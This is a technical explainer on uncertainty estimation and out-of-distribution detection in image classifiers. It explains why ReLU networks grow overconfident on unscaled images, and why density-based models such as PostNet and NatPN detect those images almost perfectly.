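Here AUC-PR and the minimum are on a scale of 0 to 1. A score of 40 becomes 0.34 on the MNIST pools, where chance becomes 0.09, and 0.27 on the CIFAR10 pool with random splits, where chance becomes 0.17. Guessing therefore still scores differently on the two kinds of pool after rescaling. Boyd and colleagues say that rescaling reduces the effect of the mix without eliminating it. AUROC is simpler to compare across pools because its chance level is always 50.

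Lampert and Gançarski prove that changing the share of positives can change which of two methods has the higher AUC-PR, even when each method ranks the images as it did before. A narrow win on a pool with five foreign images for every digit might therefore not hold on a pool with equal numbers of each.

Charpentier and colleagues also use AUC-PR to measure whether a model is more certain about its correct predictions than about its wrong ones. Correct predictions are the positive class, so the chance level is the model's accuracy. PostNet scores 99.97 on this measure for MNIST, but its accuracy is 99.28%, so a random ranking would score about 99.3. Models with different accuracies therefore have different chance levels, even when they are tested on the same images.

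## Why do ordinary classifiers grow more confident on unscaled images?

Each pixel value in an unscaled image is 255 times its value in the scaled version. In most image classifiers, the logits grow roughly in proportion to the pixel values. The gaps between the logits grow too, and the softmax turns a large gap into a probability near 100%. A class that is only slightly more probable than the others on the scaled image can therefore get a probability near 100% on the unscaled one.

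With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Each layer of a network normally adds constants, called biases, to its weighted sums. In a network without biases, multiplying the pixels by 255 multiplies the gap by exactly 255. Suppose a scaled picture of a shoe produces a gap of 0.02, which gives a confidence of 50.5%. Without scaling, the gap becomes 5.1 and the confidence 99.4%. A real digit with a gap of 5 has a confidence of 99.3%, so the unscaled shoe ranks above it. If this happens with most of the foreign images, the detection score falls below chance.

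The effect is similar with ten classes. If one logit is 0.02 above nine equal ones for the scaled image, the top probability is 10.2%, compared with 94.8% for the unscaled image.

### Why the logits keep growing

Many image networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone:

$$\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$$

With a bias, a unit might compute $\max(0, 2x - 1)$. It outputs 0 up to $x = 0.5$ and then rises linearly, reaching 1 at $x = 1$ and 509 at $x = 255$. The bias changes the output for small inputs but has little effect for large ones.

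A whole network works the same way. Its units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every unit is either on or off. The network is therefore a plain linear function plus a constant inside any one region. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They proved that if one multiplies an image $x$ by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ at the image $\alpha x$ is

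$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The constants $a_k$ stay the same while the first term grows with $\alpha$, so the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from all the others.

Their theorem requires only that no two classes share the same $v_k$ in any region. They consider this condition very weak, because a normally trained network would hardly violate it unless its output were constant. Under this condition, for almost every image $x$ and any small $\epsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha$ at which the softmax gives some class a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the top probability goes to 1. The rare exceptions include images for which the two leading classes grow at exactly the same rate.

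The theorem doesn't guarantee that 255 is a large enough factor for a particular network and image. Nor does it guarantee that the network predicts the same class for the scaled image as it does at very large factors, since units can switch on or off as the factor grows. Hein and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images whose pixel values are within the valid range, so it is much more relevant to unscaled images.

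Adjusting the softmax afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number, so a temperature of 10 would reduce the gap of 5.1 to 0.51 and the confidence to 62%. But it would also shrink the gaps for the real digits by a factor of 10. With two classes, the ranking of images by confidence stays the same, so the detection score does too.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes this overconfidence as an established result but warns that people often overstate its scope, because the theorem is about ReLU. The theorem also covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, and max pooling. Charpentier and colleagues used both in their small image networks. The theorem doesn't cover GELU, a smooth function common in newer networks, but similar growth is plausible there because GELU is nearly identical to ReLU for large inputs.

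### What happened on MNIST

The table gives the epistemic AUC-PR of the competing methods in the 2020 Posterior Network paper. Chance is about 16.7 in every column, and the lowest possible score is 8.8.

| Method | KMNIST, scaled | KMNIST, unscaled | FashionMNIST, scaled | FashionMNIST, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 93.0 | 32.0 | 95.0 | 27.5 |
| Ensemble | 96.5 | 42.3 | 96.8 | 37.7 |
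| Distilled ensemble | 85.2 | 10.7 | 94.1 | 12.0 |
| Prior Network, KL | 93.4 | 9.8 | 98.2 | 10.1 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 53.8 | 8.9 | 72.2 | 9.0 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL, trained with FashionMNIST | 78.1 | 9.1 | 100.0 | 87.5 |

The distilled ensemble is a single network trained to reproduce the predictions of ten networks as a Dirichlet distribution. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It isn't symmetric, and the two kinds of Prior Network differ in the direction of the KL divergence used in their training loss.

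Five of the six methods did far worse on both unscaled sets. Dropout and the ensemble lost more than 50 points but stayed above chance, so their variance still carried some information. The distilled ensemble and the Prior Networks trained on noise fell to near the minimum score because almost all unscaled images received lower uncertainty scores than the digits.

The softmax theorem doesn't fully explain the Prior Networks' scores, because it concerns the gaps between logits, while total evidence depends on how large the logits are. Dirichlet parameters must be positive, and a common way to ensure this is to exponentiate each logit, $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$. The target of 1 for every class of an OOD training example then corresponds to logits of 0. Charpentier and colleagues set the target for the correct class of an ID image to 100, which corresponds to a logit of about 4.6.

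Suppose that a scaled KMNIST character has a largest logit of 0.1 and that the other nine are close to 0. Its total evidence is about 10, far below the roughly 109 of a typical digit, so the network detects it as out-of-distribution. In a network without biases, the unscaled character's largest logit is 255 times as large, at 25.5, and its evidence is over 100 billion. If all ten logits of the scaled character were $-0.1$ instead, the unscaled character's evidence would be almost zero and the network would detect it. In this simplified case, a largest logit of just 0.018 on the scaled image is enough to give the unscaled image as much evidence as a digit.

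This also suggests why training on noise within the valid range doesn't help. The training loss is low when the logits for noise are close to 0. A deviation of 0.05 hardly matters at that scale, but it becomes decisive when multiplied by 255. Noise images also cover few of the possible directions of an image. A 784-pixel image of uniform noise almost always has a norm of about 16 and looks like grey speckle throughout. Training on such images puts little constraint on the network's output for a bright pen stroke on a black background, and even less on its output for an image with a norm of 3,000.

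Charpentier and colleagues trained a Prior Network on MNIST and plotted where unscaled FashionMNIST images end up in its last hidden layer, which has only two dimensions. The images fell in regions of high certainty. It is unclear what noise they used in training. Their main text describes uniform noise on the valid domain, but a figure caption gives the range as 0 to 255 for this network. The two descriptions agree if they divided the noise by 255 before training. If they didn't, the network failed even though its training examples had pixel values as large as those of the test images.

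The Prior Network trained with FashionMNIST scored 87.5 on unscaled FashionMNIST and 9.1 on unscaled KMNIST, probably because each unscaled picture of clothing lies in the same direction as its scaled version. Training on the scaled pictures pushed the evidence down in those directions, and for most pictures it apparently stayed low further out. The network had no such training on Japanese characters. It scored only 78.1 on scaled KMNIST, so it was already giving some characters as much evidence as digits. Its FashionMNIST score also varied more on unscaled images, with a standard error of 5.0 compared with 0.0 on scaled ones.

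### When the members of an ensemble disagree

Disagreement between an ensemble's members provides information that a single network lacks. Far from the training data, every member may be nearly 100% confident, but not necessarily in the same class. Each member has its own weights and therefore its own $v_k$, so one may classify an unscaled house number as a truck and another as a frog.

Suppose that, for a house number, nine of ten members give 100% to "truck" and one gives 100% to "frog". The probability of "truck" then averages 0.90, with a variance of 0.09. For an ordinary photograph of a truck, the members' probabilities might have a standard deviation of 0.03, or a variance of 0.0009. The one disagreeing member makes the variance a hundred times larger, so the epistemic ranking puts the house number near the bottom. The aleatoric ranking uses only the average, so it puts the house number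 above the many real CIFAR10 photographs whose top probability is below 0.90. If all ten members give 100% to "truck", the variance is zero and the house number ranks above almost every real photograph.

Charpentier and colleagues found both good and bad results on unscaled SVHN. An ensemble of small networks, each with three convolutional and three dense layers, had an epistemic score of 90.0 and an aleatoric score of 63.2. An ensemble of VGG16 networks, a much larger standard design, scored 24.4 and 21.1. The 24.4 is within one standard error (3.7) of chance, which is 27.8 on its pool. On scaled SVHN, the VGG16 ensemble had the higher epistemic score, 75.1 compared with 55.2 for the small one.

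They don't explain this gap. The two ensembles used different data splits, but the two pools' chance levels differ by only about four points, far too little to explain the gap. The VGG16 members may have predicted the same wrong class more often, possibly because of their normalisation layers. Counting how many members predict the same label for each unscaled image would test this explanation.

In the NatPN paper, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues repeated the comparison with new CIFAR10 models. On out-of-domain images, their ensemble had an epistemic score of 89.2 and an aleatoric score of 25.3. Its accuracy was 90.0%, close to the VGG16 ensemble's 91.3% and well above the small ensemble's 81.2%, so higher accuracy doesn't by itself prevent the members from disagreeing. However, the epistemic score has a standard error of 7.6, so the result varied a lot between runs. On the motor data,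 the gap was even larger, with an epistemic score of 99.97 and an aleatoric score of 27.2.

Dropout gets its different predictions from one set of weights, so its passes should agree more often than separately trained networks do. Its scores fit this expectation. On unscaled SVHN, dropout with the small network had an epistemic score of 47.1, about half the ensemble's score but above the chance level of 31.6. In the NatPN paper, dropout scored 49.7 on the out-of-domain images for CIFAR10.

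Methods that use a single network can't measure disagreement between networks. The distilled ensemble got the minimum score on unscaled SVHN, although an ensemble of the same small design scored 90.0. It had learned to imitate its teachers' spread on the training images, but it didn't reproduce that spread on inputs so far from them. Of the small Prior Networks, the reverse-KL version also got the minimum score, and the KL version scored 20.3.

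Training a Prior Network on real photographs instead of noise didn't help with the unscaled images either. In the VGG16 experiment on the official split, replacing noise with CIFAR100 as the OOD training set raised the reverse-KL network's score on scaled SVHN from 55.4 to 73.4 but lowered its score on unscaled SVHN from 51.3 to 50.3.

Tasks that don't use a softmax provide further evidence that it hides disagreement. When a network predicts a number, such as how many people will rent a bike, nothing limits the size of its output. If two ensemble members' predictions differ by 2 on a normal input and both grow in proportion to the input, they differ by 510 when the input is 255 times as large. In the NatPN paper's bike-rental test, both dropout and the ensemble scored at least 99.99 on out-of-domain data. Evidential regression, which uses one network to predict the parameters of a distribution,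 scored 35.0 with a standard error of 17.0.

### Limiting confidence far from the data

ReLU networks are overconfident because of their architecture, so Hein and colleagues looked at alternatives. They proved that a radial basis function network gives nearly equal class probabilities far from all the training images. Its logits are sums of terms that shrink as the distance to each training image grows, so they all approach zero there.

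They also proposed a training method for ReLU networks. It searches near each noise image for the input with the highest confidence and trains the network to give that input a low-confidence prediction. This lowers confidence within the box of valid images, but the trained network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies outside the box.

A different approach is to represent uncertainty about the weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the trained network but replace the weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution. The centre of the Gaussian is at the trained weights $\mu$, and its covariance $\Sigma$ describes how far they could plausibly vary. For two classes, they replace the gap between the logits with approximately

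$$z = \frac{\mu \cdot \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma \phi}}$$

where $\phi$ is the output of the layer before the last. The numerator is the ordinary gap, and $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$ is its variance. If $\phi$ becomes 255 times larger, so does the gap, but its standard deviation grows by the same factor. The ratio levels off instead of growing without limit.

In the earlier example, suppose the gap of 0.02 has a standard deviation of 0.02. At 255 times the distance, the gap and its standard deviation are both 5.1. The formula then gives $z = 1.52$ and a confidence of 82% instead of 99.4%. The confidence never exceeds 83%, however far the input moves along the same line.

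Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for two classes, such a limit exists and is below 100%. The limit depends on the covariance, so it need not be close to 50%. A wider Gaussian lowers the limit but also lowers the confidence on ordinary test images. They chose the width using validation images and uniform noise, with the aim of low confidence on the noise. In their test on two MNIST digits, the average confidence on real digits fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, while the AUROC for detecting noise multiplied by 100 rose from 0.2 to 99.6.

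Their proof covers only two classes, so they tested the case of more classes experimentally, on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. All scores are AUROC, where 50 is chance level.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.1 | 10.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Gaussian over the last layer | 9.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian over all layers, Kronecker-factored | 97.3 | 87.6 |

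The last-layer version failed on MNIST, although Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data. Its average confidence was 99.9% on the noise, higher than the 98.4% on real digits. The all-layer version, which uses a compact approximation of the covariance matrix, worked on both datasets, but it took 21.5 seconds to predict the MNIST test set, compared with 0.9 seconds for the last-layer version. None of these scores are for unscaled KMNIST or SVHN, so it isn't clear how either version would do on the OODom test.

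Meinke and Hein (2019) give a stronger guarantee in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. Their method mixes the classifier's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the $M$ classes:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x)\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is an estimated density of the training images, $p_{\text{out}}$ is an estimated density of images in general, and $\lambda$ sets how common foreign images are assumed to be. Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and the method keeps every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ wider than those in $p_{\text{in}}$. Far from the training images, both densities approach zero, but $p_{\text{in}}$ shrinks much faster. The uniform part then outweighs the network's prediction, so every class gets a probability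 close to $1/M$, however confident the network is.

The theorem also gives an explicit distance beyond which no class can have a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/M$. It holds for any number of classes and any classifier, including ReLU networks. The method raised test error only slightly on the smaller problems, from 0.5% to 0.6% on MNIST and from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR10. On CIFAR100 the error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

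Unlike ensembles or the last-layer Gaussian, this method needs a large set of foreign images for training. Meinke and Hein used the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. Their main experiments use images within the valid range, so the argument that the method works on unscaled images depends on the theorem. The guarantee comes entirely from the two densities, so the method is partly density-based, although it fits the densities to the images rather than to learned features.

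## Why do density-based models detect unscaled images almost perfectly?

With its small image networks, the Posterior Network (PostNet) scores 100 on unscaled KMNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN. Its internal features grow with the pixel values, just as an ordinary classifier's logits do, but PostNet evaluates each image's features under a probability density fitted to the training data. That density is close to zero for very large values, so large features lead to little evidence and high uncertainty.

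### From an image to a count of evidence

PostNet begins with an encoder, an ordinary image network that reduces an image $x$ to a short list of numbers $z$, its features. Charpentier and colleagues use six features by default. For each class $c$, PostNet also learns a probability density $p(z \mid c)$ over the features, which is high where training images of that class tend to land. The Dirichlet parameter of the class is then

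$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c \, p(z \mid c)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training images in the class and 1 is the count that every class starts with. A clear 3 lands where only the density for 3 is high, so it gets one large parameter. A scrawl that could be a 0 or a 6 should land where both of those densities are high, which gives two large parameters and represents a known tie. If an image lands where all ten densities are low, every parameter stays close to 1.

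Densities fitted directly to pixels work badly for detecting foreign images. Glow, for example, can't tell CIFAR10 photographs from SVHN house numbers. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that directions in which the training data varies little can dominate the density, and foreign data can then get a higher density than the training data. It adds that even a perfect density estimate doesn't guarantee good anomaly detection. Charpentier and colleagues avoid some of these problems by fitting the density to a few features that the encoder learned for classification.

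### What a normalising flow does

The densities in PostNet are normalising flows. A normalising flow makes a complicated density out of a simple one by means of an invertible map. In the usual version, which *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) also describes, the map $g$ turns the data into points that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. To find the density at $z$, one looks up the Gaussian density $p_0$ at the point $g(z)$ and corrects for how much the map stretches space there:

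$$p(z) = p_0(g(z)) \, \left|\det \frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

With a single feature and the map $g(z) = 2z$, the density is $2\,p_0(2z)$, a bell curve half as wide and twice as high as the original, so the area under it is still one. A map that stretches some places more than others can make the curve lopsided or give it several peaks, but the area is still one.

PostNet uses radial flows, which move points towards or away from a centre $z_0$:

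$$g(z) = z + \beta \, \frac{z - z_0}{a + \|z - z_0\|}$$

PostNet learns $a$, $\beta$ and $z_0$ for each map and applies six such maps in a row. Together they have only 80 parameters per class, compared with 138 million in the VGG16 encoder. The fraction always has length less than 1, so one map can move a point by at most $|\beta|$. A point thousands of units from the centre therefore stays far away from it, and the Gaussian density at that distance is practically zero.

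### Why evidence runs out

Since each density integrates to one, the evidence for a class, added up over the whole feature space, always equals the number of training images in that class:

$$\int N_c \, p(z \mid c) \, dz = N_c$$

Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. Raising the density around the training images leaves less for everywhere else, so PostNet can learn to give low evidence to unfamiliar inputs without seeing any during training. A Prior Network has no such limit, so its evidence can be high everywhere at once.

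Suppose a model has one feature, $z$, and ten classes, each with 4,200 training images, about the number per digit in the MNIST experiments. The density for the digit 3 is a standard normal curve centred at 0, and the other nine classes have curves of the same shape centred at 20, 40 and so on up to 180. At $z = 1$, the density for 3 is 0.242, which gives $4{,}200 \times 0.242 \approx 1{,}016$ counts. The other classes add almost nothing at any of the points below.

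| Feature $z$ | Counts for "3" | Total evidence | Highest expected probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,016 | 1,026 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 28.6 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 10.6 | 0.15 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 255 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.303 |

If the encoder has no biases, an image with $z = 1$ when scaled has $z = 255$ when unscaled. The count at $z = 255$ is about $10^{-14117}$, which a computer stores as zero. All ten parameters therefore revert to 1, and the entropy of the expected probabilities reaches $\ln 10 = 2.303$, the maximum for ten classes. The entropies that Charpentier and colleagues plotted for PostNet on unscaled FashionMNIST and SVHN images were close to this maximum.

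The evidence drops below one count at about $z = 3.85$. Multiplying an image by 255 takes it past that point if its feature on the scaled route is above just 0.015. With a softmax classifier, the same growth would push the predicted probability close to 1.

### How PostNet learns without foreign images

PostNet trains the encoder and the flows together. For a training image with the correct class $y$, the loss is

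$$\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y) - \lambda \, H(\text{Dir}(\alpha))$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and $H$ is the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution.

$\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y)$ is the usual cross-entropy loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution of class probabilities. It falls when the correct class gets more evidence and rises when other classes do, so the encoder has to place different classes in different parts of the feature space. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, it also depends on the total evidence. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give expected probabilities of 50/50 and an ordinary cross-entropy of 0.693, but the averaged loss is 1 for (1, 1) and 0.696 for (100, 100). Training therefore moves the features of training images into dense regions even when their labels are ambiguous.

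The entropy term pushes the evidence down, because a flat Dirichlet distribution has the highest entropy. Its weight $\lambda$ is only 0.00001, so it mainly stops the evidence from growing without limit. For a clear image with no evidence for any other class, the two parts of the loss balance when the correct class's parameter is about $1/\lambda$, or 100,000.

Neither term involves a foreign image. Low evidence elsewhere is a side effect of the budget.

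Charpentier and colleagues tested how much this loss contributes by replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy. The epistemic score on the held-out classes of Sensorless Drive, the motor dataset, fell from 88.7 to 82.6. They also tried adding flows to an already trained encoder. This generally did worse than joint training, scoring 71.8 on the motor data, but it scored 99.9 on Segment, the table of image patches, where the full model scored 98.1.

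### What happens without the flow

Removing the flows had a much larger effect. Without them, the network outputs its Dirichlet parameters directly, much as a Prior Network does. The chance levels and minimum scores below are based on the same assumptions about class sizes and pools as the earlier figures for Sensorless Drive.

| Dataset | With flow | Without flow | Chance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
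| Sensorless Drive | 88.7 | 31.2 | 47.4 | 28.7 |
| Segment | 98.1 | 35.5 | 54.5 | 34.3 |

Both scores without the flow are well below chance and close to the minimum. The model assigned more evidence to almost all inputs from held-out classes than to inputs from the classes it was trained on.

The result on the motor data is hard to interpret because accuracy also fell, from 98.0% to 55.4%, and a network that hasn't learned the task may give unreliable evidence for that reason alone. On Segment, accuracy only fell from 96.5% to 93.1%, so poor classification can't explain the drop in detection, which is good evidence that the flow is responsible for detection on that table. Charpentier and colleagues don't report the same experiment for images. The closest comparison is with the Prior Networks, which also lack a density and got close to the minimum score on unscaled KMNIST, but they also have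 a different loss and use noise as training data.

### NatPN uses a single density

The Natural Posterior Network (NatPN) separates the question of which class an image belongs to from the question of how familiar it is. A linear layer turns the features into ordinary class probabilities $\chi_c$, as in a softmax classifier. One flow, shared by all the classes, gives the evidence $n$:

$$n = N_H \, p(z), \qquad \alpha_c = 1 + n \, \chi_c$$

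The class probabilities can still be badly overconfident, but the low density gives them almost no weight in the final prediction. Suppose an unscaled shoe gets a probability of 99% for the digit 7, and its evidence $n$ is 0.001. The parameter for 7 is then 1.00099, the other nine are almost exactly 1, and the final probability of 7 is 10.01%.

The budget $N_H$ no longer has to equal the number of training images. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues point out that densities are very small when there are many features. For points drawn from a standard normal distribution with $H$ features, the average density is $1/(\sqrt{4\pi})^H$, which is 0.28 for one feature and about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ for 16. With a budget of 42,000, even an ordinary digit would get less than 0.0001 counts. They therefore let the budget grow exponentially with the number of features, and found this more stable than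 a budget equal to the number of training images.

NatPN also trains the flow alone before and after the joint training, to fit the density more closely to the features. It uses one flow where PostNet uses ten, and is somewhat faster, taking 76 milliseconds for a batch of 4,096 CIFAR10-sized images, compared with 89 for PostNet and 362 for an ensemble of five networks.

*Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also pairs a posterior network with a flow, in this case to find unfamiliar regions in street scenes. Unlike PostNet, its method trains on outliers, made by combining street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset with images from COCO.

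### The theorem about inputs far from the data

A budget alone doesn't rule out a narrow spike of high density far from the training data. Theorem 1 in the NatPN paper covers the limiting case.

It is about a NatPN model whose encoder $f$ is a ReLU network. Within each of the network's linear regions, the encoder has the form $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row for each feature and one column for each pixel. The theorem assumes that the rows of $V$ are linearly independent in every region and that the density has bounded derivatives, so it can't be infinitely steep anywhere. Then, for almost every input $x$,

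$$p(f(\delta x)) \to 0 \quad \text{as} \quad \delta \to \infty$$

The proof has three steps:

1. As in the theorem by Hein and colleagues, the input $\delta x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the features are $\delta Vx + a$ and move along a straight line.
2. Unless $Vx$ is exactly zero, the features move infinitely far away along that line.
3. A density with bounded derivatives must approach zero at infinity. If it kept rising above some level $\epsilon$ further and further out, each of those points would have a small ball around it where the density is at least $\epsilon/2$. Because the steepness is limited, the balls could all have the same size. Infinitely many separate balls like this would contain an infinite amount of probability, but the total is one.

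In the published proof, the third step instead relies on the area under the density along the straight line being finite because the total probability is one. This doesn't follow when there are two or more features. A density can have a ridge that gets thinner and thinner along a line, so that the ridge contains little probability although the area under the density along that line is infinite. The argument with the balls avoids this gap, so the theorem still holds.

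### How realistic are its conditions?

The ReLU condition is easy to meet, and the proof also works for the leaky ReLU in the experiments.

The density condition holds for the radial flows in PostNet. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues prove that the density goes to zero at infinity for radial flows and for mixtures of Gaussians. The theorem is about NatPN, but the same argument applies to each of PostNet's ten class densities.

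Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues write that if $V$ has independent rows, only the zero input has $Vx = 0$. That can't be true for an encoder with fewer features than pixels. If the encoder reduces 784 pixels to 16 features, the inputs with $Vx = 0$ form a space of 768 dimensions. Multiplying such an input by a large factor doesn't change its features, as long as the input stays in the same region. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem only covers almost every input, and a 768-dimensional space has no volume within a 784-dimensional one. But an image close to that space has a very small $Vx$, so its features grow very slowly as it is scaled up.

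A limit doesn't guarantee the result at a factor of 255. In the one-feature example, an image whose feature is 0.01 on the scaled route has a value of 2.55 on the unscaled route and still gets about 65 counts for "3". With several features, one large value is usually enough to bring the density close to zero. If six features each have a typical size of 1, their distance from the centre is about 2.4 on the scaled route and over 600 on the unscaled one, which makes near-perfect scores likely.

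An unscaled image is $255x$, so the OODom test moves inputs in the direction that the theorem covers. A score of 100 confirms that the factor was large enough for that model and those images. It isn't independent evidence that the model detects images that are unfamiliar in other ways. The theorem doesn't cover scaled images of clothes or house numbers, because their pixel values are no larger than those of the training images.

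### The scores

The table gives PostNet's epistemic AUC-PR in the 2020 experiments. A random detector would score 16.7 for the two MNIST rows, 31.6 for CIFAR10 with random splits and 27.8 with the official split.

| Training data and encoder | Foreign images | Scaled | Unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | KMNIST | 94.6 | 100 |
| MNIST, small network | FashionMNIST | 97.2 | 100 |
| CIFAR10, small network | SVHN | 72.8 | 100 |
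| CIFAR10, VGG16, random splits | SVHN | 77.7 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR10, VGG16, official split | SVHN | 75.6 | 92.1 |

On scaled images, the ensemble did slightly better than PostNet on KMNIST, and one of the Prior Networks trained on noise did slightly better on FashionMNIST. Both did much worse than PostNet on the unscaled versions.

The NatPN paper repeats the comparison with new encoders and different preprocessing, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020.

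| Training data | Foreign inputs | PostNet | NatPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KMNIST | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| MNIST | OODom | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 79.2 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR10 | CelebA | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR10 | OODom | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| Sensorless Drive | Held-out classes | 92.6 | 79.5 |
| Sensorless Drive | OODom | 100 | 100 |

The clear exceptions to near-perfect detection on unscaled images are PostNet with VGG16 on the official split, at 92.1, and both models in the later CIFAR10 experiment. All of them still score far above chance. NatPN's 94.9 has a standard error of 3.1, so some training runs did noticeably worse than others.

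A score in the low nineties has at least two possible explanations. Some unscaled images may keep a lot of evidence because their features grow too slowly, or some ordinary CIFAR10 photographs may get so little evidence that they rank among the unscaled images. We can't tell which is happening from AUC-PR, but a histogram of the total evidence for both groups would show it.

An ensemble that adds up the evidence from five NatPN models scored 98.9 on the same CIFAR10 test, with a standard error of 0.3. The individual models probably make different mistakes, because adding up their evidence would hardly have helped if they had all failed on the same images.

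A method doesn't need a normalising flow to detect unscaled images almost perfectly. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues also tested SNGP, which limits how much the encoder can distort distances and puts a Gaussian process on top. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. With images ranked by aleatoric uncertainty, SNGP scored 100 on the unscaled (OODom) images for MNIST, where an ordinary network scored 47.5, and 96.0 on those for CIFAR10. SNGP's uncertainty, like PostNet's, depends on how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

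### Why scaled house numbers are harder

PostNet's evidence depends only on the features. If the encoder gives a house number the same features as a truck, both images get the same densities, however well the flows fit the training data. This is called feature collapse, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives it as a reason densities over features can fail to capture epistemic uncertainty.

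An encoder whose only feature is the difference in brightness between the left and right halves of an image could give a digit and a scaled shoe the same value, 1. Both would then get 1,016 counts of evidence for "3", so the shoe would look as familiar as the digit. Without scaling, the shoe's feature would be 255 and its evidence would disappear. Feature collapse can therefore ruin detection of the scaled image without affecting detection of the unscaled one.

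Training can lead an encoder to discard information in this way, because the loss measures only how well it separates the known classes. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a model that classifies objects by shape and whose features contain no information about colour. Such a model would probably not detect a change in an image's colours.

Feature collapse would explain why PostNet scores 72.8 on scaled SVHN and 100 on the unscaled version. The features that separate animals from vehicles may not include whatever makes a house number different from both. However, Charpentier and colleagues don't measure how much the features of the two datasets overlap, and misclassified photographs may also contribute to the lower score. The small PostNet misclassifies about a quarter of its CIFAR10 test photographs. If many of these fall in regions of low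 density, they rank below house numbers even when the house numbers also have little evidence.

### Can an encoder avoid feature collapse?

A common remedy is to make the encoder roughly preserve distances. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes this as a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, constraint. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

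$$K_L \, \|x_1 - x_2\| \;\le\; \|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \;\le\; K_U \, \|x_1 - x_2\|$$

The lower bound prevents different images from being mapped to the same features. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in an image from causing a large change in its features.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) enforces this with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving $x + h(x)$. Spectral normalisation rescales the layer's weights to limit how much $h$ can stretch distances. If the distance between any two outputs of $h$ is at most half the distance between their inputs, $x + h(x)$ multiplies each distance by between 0.5 and 1.5, so it can't map two different inputs to the same output.

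The guarantee weakens with depth. After ten such layers, the lower bound is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. The unscaled KMNIST character from the earlier example is about 3,111 away from the nearest valid scaled image, but the bound only guarantees that the two images' features are at least about 3 apart.

An encoder with very few features can't satisfy the lower bound, because any continuous map from 784 pixels to six features must send some different images to the same point. PostNet's small feature space makes the densities easier to fit, but it also makes some feature collapse unavoidable. At best, the encoder merges only images that belong together.

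Even with more features, it isn't obvious which distances to preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance measure can be hard to choose for high-dimensional data. For example, the pixel distance between two images can be large even when the only difference is that a digit has moved a few pixels to the side. Still, the constraint can work as intended. In an experiment in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024), it shrank the region around the training data where the model was certain.

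Another approach is to require that the features contain enough information to reconstruct the input. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compares this with bi-Lipschitz constraints and finds that reconstruction doesn't prevent feature collapse, while the constraints reduce it, mostly because of the residual connections. Keeping more information can also make a model worse. A model trained on MNIST did worse on coloured digits when its encoder had to represent colour, which is irrelevant to reading digits.

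## How do normalisation and preprocessing change the result?

The factor of 255 can affect an uncertainty score only if no step between the image file and the score removes it. Some preprocessing methods cancel the factor before the images reach the network, and many networks contain layers that rescale their inputs and can also cancel it. In either case, the scaled and unscaled tests become almost the same.

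### Batch normalisation

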